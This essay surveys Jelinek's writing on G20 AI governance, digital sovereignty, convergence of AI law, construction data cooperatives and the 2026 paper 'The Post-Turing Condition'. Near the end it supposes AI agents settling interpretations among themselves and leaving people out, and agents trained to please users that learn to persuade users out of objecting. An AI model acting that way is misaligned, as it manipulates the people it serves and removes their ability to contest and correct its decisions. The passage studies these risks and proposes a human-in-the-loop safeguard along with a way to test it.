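A revised version appeared in the first issue of the journal *AI and Ethics* before the end of November 2020, with Wallach now listed second. ACM SIGAI's *AI Policy Nuggets II* (2020), a news post from a computer scientists' association, listed it among articles relevant to public policy. The article's abstract calls the G20 itself "the appropriate regime complex", whereas the T20 brief treats the G20 as one actor in a larger complex. The T20 wording is clearer because the committee was meant to link the G20 to bodies outside it.

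The G20 governments did not take up the proposal. In August 2021, Schmitt cited it among calls for a stronger G20 role, but added that "no such progress has materialized to date". T20 India (2023) again asked the G20 to lead on AI governance, this time with more participation from the Global South. In their New Delhi declaration of September 2023, the leaders promised only to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI", as quoted in the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024).

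The G20's closest equivalent to the committee was a task force on AI, data governance and innovation under South Africa's presidency in 2025. The G20's *Chair's Statement* from its meeting in Cape Town on 30 September supports safe and trustworthy AI in public services, and notes a UNESCO paper on training civil servants. The task force resembled the voluntary forum more than the committee, because it belonged to one country's presidency and had no standing role in coordinating other institutions. The United States then boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November and took over the presidency in December. A new host can easily drop a body that depends on the presidency, and the permanent charter was meant to prevent that.

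### The UN and Shanghai bodies

Governments have since created international AI bodies outside the G20. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, was founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

| Body | Nearest part of the 2020 proposal | Main difference |
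|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Strategic foresight | Assesses evidence and does not coordinate policy |
| UN Global Dialogue | Coordinating Forum | Belongs to the UN, where nearly every country has a seat |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A permanent institution for cooperation on AI | Stands outside the G20 and began as one power's initiative |

The similarities do not show that Jelinek, Wallach and Kerimi influenced any of these bodies. The UN had its own plans in 2020, when the Secretary-General proposed an advisory body on global AI cooperation. Monitoring, regular meetings and consultation are also fairly obvious features to propose for an international institution.

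The Global Dialogue has the wide membership that the G20 lacks, but like the proposed forum, it has to find a way to turn yearly talks into agreed action. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommends a step-by-step roadmap with clear priorities and a predictable process. The Shanghai organisation has the permanence that the three wanted, but its ability to bring rivals together depends largely on whether the United States and its allies are willing to work through an institution that China initiated. With separate bodies in New York, Geneva, Paris and Shanghai, there is now more to coordinate than in 2020, and still no body is responsible for coordinating it.

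## Digital sovereignty and his later writing on AI

Digital sovereignty was the first theme Jelinek and his co-authors set for their G20 committee, and three years later he made it the subject of *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. It means a state's control over the data, technology and digital markets it depends on. Jelinek thinks states have a right to this control, but he fears they will use it in ways that split the world into closed blocs, which is the trap in the title.

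### Why he considers it legitimate

*From Past to Future*, an essay for the Hertie School's blog, is the shortest version of Jelinek's argument. He derives digital sovereignty from the principles of self-determination and independence in the UN Charter, and argues that a country should be able to govern its digital markets according to its own values. Laws alone do not achieve this, because a government without technical expertise or capable domestic companies has little choice about which technology to use. He therefore also counts expertise, standards and a domestic technology industry as part of sovereignty. This broad definition covers industrial policy as well as areas such as privacy law.

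His other reason comes from the history of globalisation. In the 1990s and 2000s, governments that wanted its benefits had to adopt policies that global markets approved of, an arrangement that the American journalist Thomas Friedman called the "golden straitjacket". Jelinek fears a digital version, in which a few companies dominate and the risks to privacy and security grow. He sees the demand for sovereignty partly as an attempt to avoid it.

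### How it could divide the world

Jelinek bases his warning on the history of the telephone monopolies. The five dominant operators used profits from long-distance calls to keep local calls cheap. Poorer countries had few long-distance calls, so they could not fund development in the same way. Until the 1980s the ITU supported this system internationally and did little to help these countries acquire technology. Jelinek calls the result one of the most influential cartels in history.

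He thinks governments are now re-regulating the whole digital economy in a similar way. The United States has tried to contain China's technological rise, and China has responded by trying harder to become self-reliant. Europe worries about Chinese equipment, while the US government regards European privacy and cybersecurity rules as protectionist. Each of these policies is defensible, but each also gives other governments a reason to put up their own barriers. Countries in the Global South also want control over their data, and they could have to choose between an American and a Chinese system.

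Legitimate sovereignty is hard to distinguish from protectionism. Jelinek mostly separates them by purpose. In his account, states used to intervene for growth and development but are now mainly concerned with rivalry, security and risk. But governments usually have several purposes at once and can emphasise whichever sounds best.

China, his main success story, illustrates the problem. It had fewer than two million telephones in 1978. To catch up, it required Western companies to transfer technology to state-owned firms, form joint ventures and build factories in China. Jelinek thinks a period of protection is often necessary for development. By the same reasoning, Europe could justify protecting its AI companies, since it is behind the United States and China. It would be easier to judge policies by their effects, such as whether foreign companies can still enter the market and whether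 their products still work with domestic ones.

In late 2023, the Taihe Institute's magazine published Powell's *Digital Westphalia*, which took a more hopeful view of sovereignty. Powell wanted states to take charge of information technology again, but with open-source software and common protocols so that their systems would remain compatible. Jelinek was less optimistic in an interview with Evan Tangen in the same issue. He welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that the United States and China had both just signed, but still expected more fragmentation. Governments were now competing over values, rules and the testing of models as well as over technology.

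The interview's introduction also dates his time at the World Economic Forum to 2011–2014. He therefore overlapped there with Danil Kerimi, one of his co-authors on the G20 proposal.

### What he recommends

Jelinek mainly recommends reforming multilateral institutions, and in the book he again proposes the G20 committee. He wants the West and China to settle their differences through diplomacy and to form a fairer partnership with the Global South. His approach is somewhat circular, because governments that do not trust each other's equipment would first have to trust a common institution.

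In the interview he also called for new incentives for companies, and said they should have to ensure their AI systems are safe rather than wait for regulators to prove them unsafe. He was wary of regulation that large companies themselves ask for. Early regulation of American telephones and railways brought certainty but also created monopolies that lasted for most of the twentieth century. He expected a global AI regulator, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, only when developers were close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

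### Is dependence itself a security risk?

The strongest objection to Jelinek's position is that open markets can leave a country dependent on a government that may turn hostile. SWP (2019), a German foreign policy institute, described Europe as dependent on China for hardware and on the United States for software and military protection. Both countries were already using this dependence to pressure Europe during the dispute over Huawei. The American secretary of state warned that allies who dealt with the company would lose access to American intelligence, and China's ambassador to the EU threatened "serious consequences" for economic and scientific cooperation.

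Chinese law makes the problem worse. Friends of Europe's *To Huawei or not to Huawei* points out that the National Intelligence Law forces companies to cooperate with China's intelligence agencies, so trusting Huawei may also mean trusting Beijing. On this view, the managers' honesty doesn't matter, because they may not be able to refuse.

Jelinek answers the objection in his book by arguing that banning suppliers by nationality gives little assurance of security, though he accepts that a foreign country could withhold supplies. His argument about security is convincing for accidental flaws, which exist in equipment from every country and which any attacker can exploit. It is less convincing for legal compulsion, because inspectors who approve equipment today can't rule out that its manufacturer will be legally required to change the software next year. The risk to supplies is a reason to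 keep several suppliers, which also makes it easier to drop one, but it does not by itself justify a ban.

By 2026 the European debate was largely about American technology. In ITIF's *The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), Matthew Kilcoyne argues that mutual dependence protects Europe better than isolation, and that Europe cannot reproduce the largest cloud services or the most advanced AI through industrial policy alone. In *Digital Sovereignty and a New Multilateralism for the AI Era* (2026), Bria favours EuroStack, a plan for European digital infrastructure, together with close cooperation with the Global South. Jelinek's position is between the two, since he accepts the case for domestic capacity but worries more than Bria about its consequences.

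### Did AI rules converge?

In April 2024, Jelinek applied these ideas to AI law in *Convergence despite differences*, an article in the Chinese state-run magazine *Beijing Review*. He claimed that the EU, the United States and China were converging on a risk-based approach, "albeit with distinct differences" (Jelinek, 2024). Under such an approach, the strictest rules apply to the most dangerous systems or uses.

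The EU's AI Act fits this description best, with bans at one end and simple transparency duties at the other. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, with additional duties for the most capable ones, so Jelinek was not quite right when he wrote that generative AI would face strict obligations only in high-risk applications. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. However, the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the duties for high-risk uses.

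For the United States, Jelinek relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order. He warned that a new president could easily revoke it, and Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to review the actions they had taken under Biden's order and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI. Some binding rules do exist at the state level, including a California law that took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks.

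Jelinek expected China to be the next major country to introduce a dedicated AI law, by 2025. China did not pass one that year. Instead it continued the issue-by-issue approach he had described, with rules on labelling AI-generated content from September 2025 and a new provision on AI in its Cybersecurity Law from January 2026.

So all three pay special attention to the systems they consider most dangerous, but they disagree about what is dangerous and how far the law should compel companies to act. Jelinek's article understates the first disagreement. He describes China's rules as a balance between innovation and social stability, but does not mention that China's 2023 measures on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values". A model that criticises the Communist Party is a risk under that rule, but hardly under European or American law. His claim accurately describes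 regulators' general method, but is much less accurate about the law.

In the article, Jelinek proposes communication channels between the international initiatives and "governance interoperability frameworks", which would help countries deal with differences between their rules without adopting identical ones.

### Data cooperatives and Bauform

Jelinek has also tried to put data sovereignty into practice in the German construction industry. He worked on this with Michael Max Bühler of Konstanz University of Applied Sciences and Konrad Nübel, both of whom also wrote with him about training workers. *Data Cooperatives as a Catalyst for Collaboration*, a concept paper by Bühler, Nübel and colleagues from February 2023, is the main publication.

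Companies working on a construction project may compete for the next job, so each has reasons to keep its data to itself. Bühler and colleagues propose a data cooperative as a "pre-competitive space of trust". The companies would own the cooperative and decide together who may use which data. A supplier might, for example, share its delivery times with everyone on a building site but keep its prices private. The project behind the paper also aimed to develop an experimental prototype.

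Bauform eG, a registered cooperative under German law that Jelinek helped to set up through his company GemeinWerk, is an attempt to build such an organisation. A presentation by Bauform describes an "app shop" for construction projects, for uses such as quality control and logistics. It also describes a link to DATEV, a cooperative that supplies software to tax advisers. The link is meant to simplify work between construction companies and their accountants. The Group on Earth Observations calls Bauform the first digital cooperative for Germany's construction industry.

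Jelinek recommends the same compromise to states, in which each participant keeps control of its data but cooperates with the others. It is probably easier for companies, which share a legal system and can take disputes to court. The paper is also partly an argument for its authors' own project. Their affiliations include GemeinWerk Ventures, the construction company Bauer and the Bavarian construction industry's association. These ties give them practical knowledge of the industry, but independent evidence on whether members share more data and finish projects faster would be more persuasive.

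Jelinek also contributed to *Data cooperatives as catalysts for collaboration* (Bühler, Calzada et al., 2023), a broader paper by sixteen authors on cooperatives and the digital commons. His co-authors include Alex Pentland, known for his work on data and society, and Trebor Scholz, a leading advocate of cooperatively owned platforms.

### *The Post-Turing Condition*

Most of Jelinek's recent publications are about AI itself. In 2025 he worked with Bühler and Nübel on a framework for automation, robotics and AI in construction. In 2026 he co-authored a review of AI in science and a paper on AI models and agents for sustainable development, according to the Group on Earth Observations. His most philosophical work is a short paper from January 2026 for the journal *The Innovation Informatics*. He wrote it with Patrick Glauner of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, Alvin Wang Graylin of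 Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Yubao Qiu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The title of *The Post-Turing Condition* (Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues, 2026) refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Jelinek and his colleagues think this is no longer the most important question. They are more concerned that machines will take over interpreting the world and that people will play a shrinking part in it. To describe how this could happen, they divide human subjectivity into four dimensions and compare AI systems with each.

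| Dimension | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A person's own experience of the world and of themselves | Systems that continually update a model of their surroundings through sensors |
| Representation | Words, images and concepts formed from experience | Today's language models |
| Meaning | What arises when people refer to the same thing and can disagree about it | Groups of agents may imitate it |
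| The Real | The physical existence that anchors experience and limits what anyone can know | No equivalent |

Meaning is the least familiar of these. Suppose two neighbours are arguing about a tree. One values its shade and the other fears it will fall on the house. Both know they are talking about the same tree, and either could change their mind. The paper calls this three-way relation between two people and an object *triangulation*. Meaning therefore requires a shared object and the possibility of further disagreement, but not consensus. The idea draws on the work of the philosopher Markus Gabriel.

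Jelinek and colleagues place language models at representation because these models learn from text and other symbols that people have produced. A person who writes about rain has usually felt it, while a model learns how people's words about rain relate to each other. This does not prevent models from reasoning or doing mathematics. Their output also affects society, because people read it and act on it.

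One objection is that many current models process images and act on computers, where they can see the results of what they do. The paper partly anticipates this by requiring a perceiving system to keep revising its internal model through contact with its environment, so adding another type of input is not enough. An agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries again does something like this, though within a narrow environment, so the boundary is less clear than the table suggests.

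The claim that AI cannot produce meaning is even harder to assess. If meaning comes from social relations, one could ask why relations between agents should not count. The paper's answer is that machines do not share the physical basis of human subjectivity, but someone who thinks meaning depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of, has no reason to accept this. The practical warning does not depend on the claim, because people could lose influence over decisions even if the agents did understand them.

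### Synthetic sociality and quadrangulation

The paper describes two further steps. *Artificial subjectivity* combines perception and representation, which gives a machine a stable point of view over time. Jelinek and his colleagues do not use the term to mean consciousness. *Synthetic sociality* begins when several such machines interact without continuous human involvement. They compare their interpretations of the same object and either agree on one or continue with several.

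The risk is that the agents agree on an interpretation among themselves and leave people out. To prevent this, Jelinek and colleagues propose *quadrangulation*, which adds a person to the triangle of two agents and an object. Agents would learn to treat an interpretation as incomplete until they had considered the person's view, and the person would have to be able to contest the interpretation. A system fails if people can no longer change the agents' agreement by disagreeing with it.

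In an invented example, Maria claims €4,000 from her insurer for water damage in her kitchen. Her AI agent classifies the cause as a burst pipe, which her policy covers, but the insurer's agent classifies it as a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The two agents exchange photographs and a plumber's invoice, settle on "a slow leak that suddenly got worse" and agree on a payment of €1,600.

With an ordinary approval step, Maria can accept or reject the offer, but the agents have already decided what happened. Under quadrangulation, they would show her that they disagreed about the cause and why it matters. Maria might then remember that she had painted the wall a week earlier and that it was dry. The agents would have to reconsider the cause, not just the amount. They would not have to agree with her, since she might be mistaken or lying, but her evidence would have to be able to change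 the result.

This is a reasonable standard for one claim. It is harder to apply when agents make thousands of small decisions a day, because nobody has time to contest them all, and someone would have to choose which ones to show. Also, if developers reward agents for satisfying the user, the agents may learn to present their conclusions so persuasively that she never objects, which would look like success.

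### How to test it

*The Post-Turing Condition* contains no experiment or implementation. A basic test of quadrangulation could give teams of agents cases like Maria's, in which the user knows something the agents do not. With some teams, the user would have only an approval button. Other teams would also be trained to depend on the user's interpretation. Researchers could measure how often a correct objection changes the outcome, how often a false one does, and how much of the user's time each method takes. If the trained teams did no better, quadrangulation would add little to ordinary human approval.

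### From states to people

States were the main actors in the 2020 proposal and the book, but they hardly appear in the 2026 paper. This change had begun by the 2023 interview, in which Jelinek described AI as statistical relationships among the artefacts of human thought and worried that people who see themselves as algorithms would lose their sense of agency. By then, his work with engineers and scientists had also brought him closer to technical research.

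His concern about exclusion is the same. In the telephone era, a few countries set the terms and poorer ones had little say, while in the 2026 paper the risk is that agents set the terms and people are left out. Across his proposals, Jelinek rarely asks the parties to agree on everything. The G20 committee was supposed to keep rivals talking, interoperability frameworks would connect different laws, and quadrangulation protects the user's ability to disagree.

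The main change is that Jelinek used to rely on negotiation between governments for a solution, whereas quadrangulation would have to be part of how developers train their agents. He and his colleagues present it as a complement to regulation, and they also ask whether anyone should build artificial subjects at all. Developers have commercial reasons to build them, so answering that question would still involve governments, which are hard to get to cooperate.
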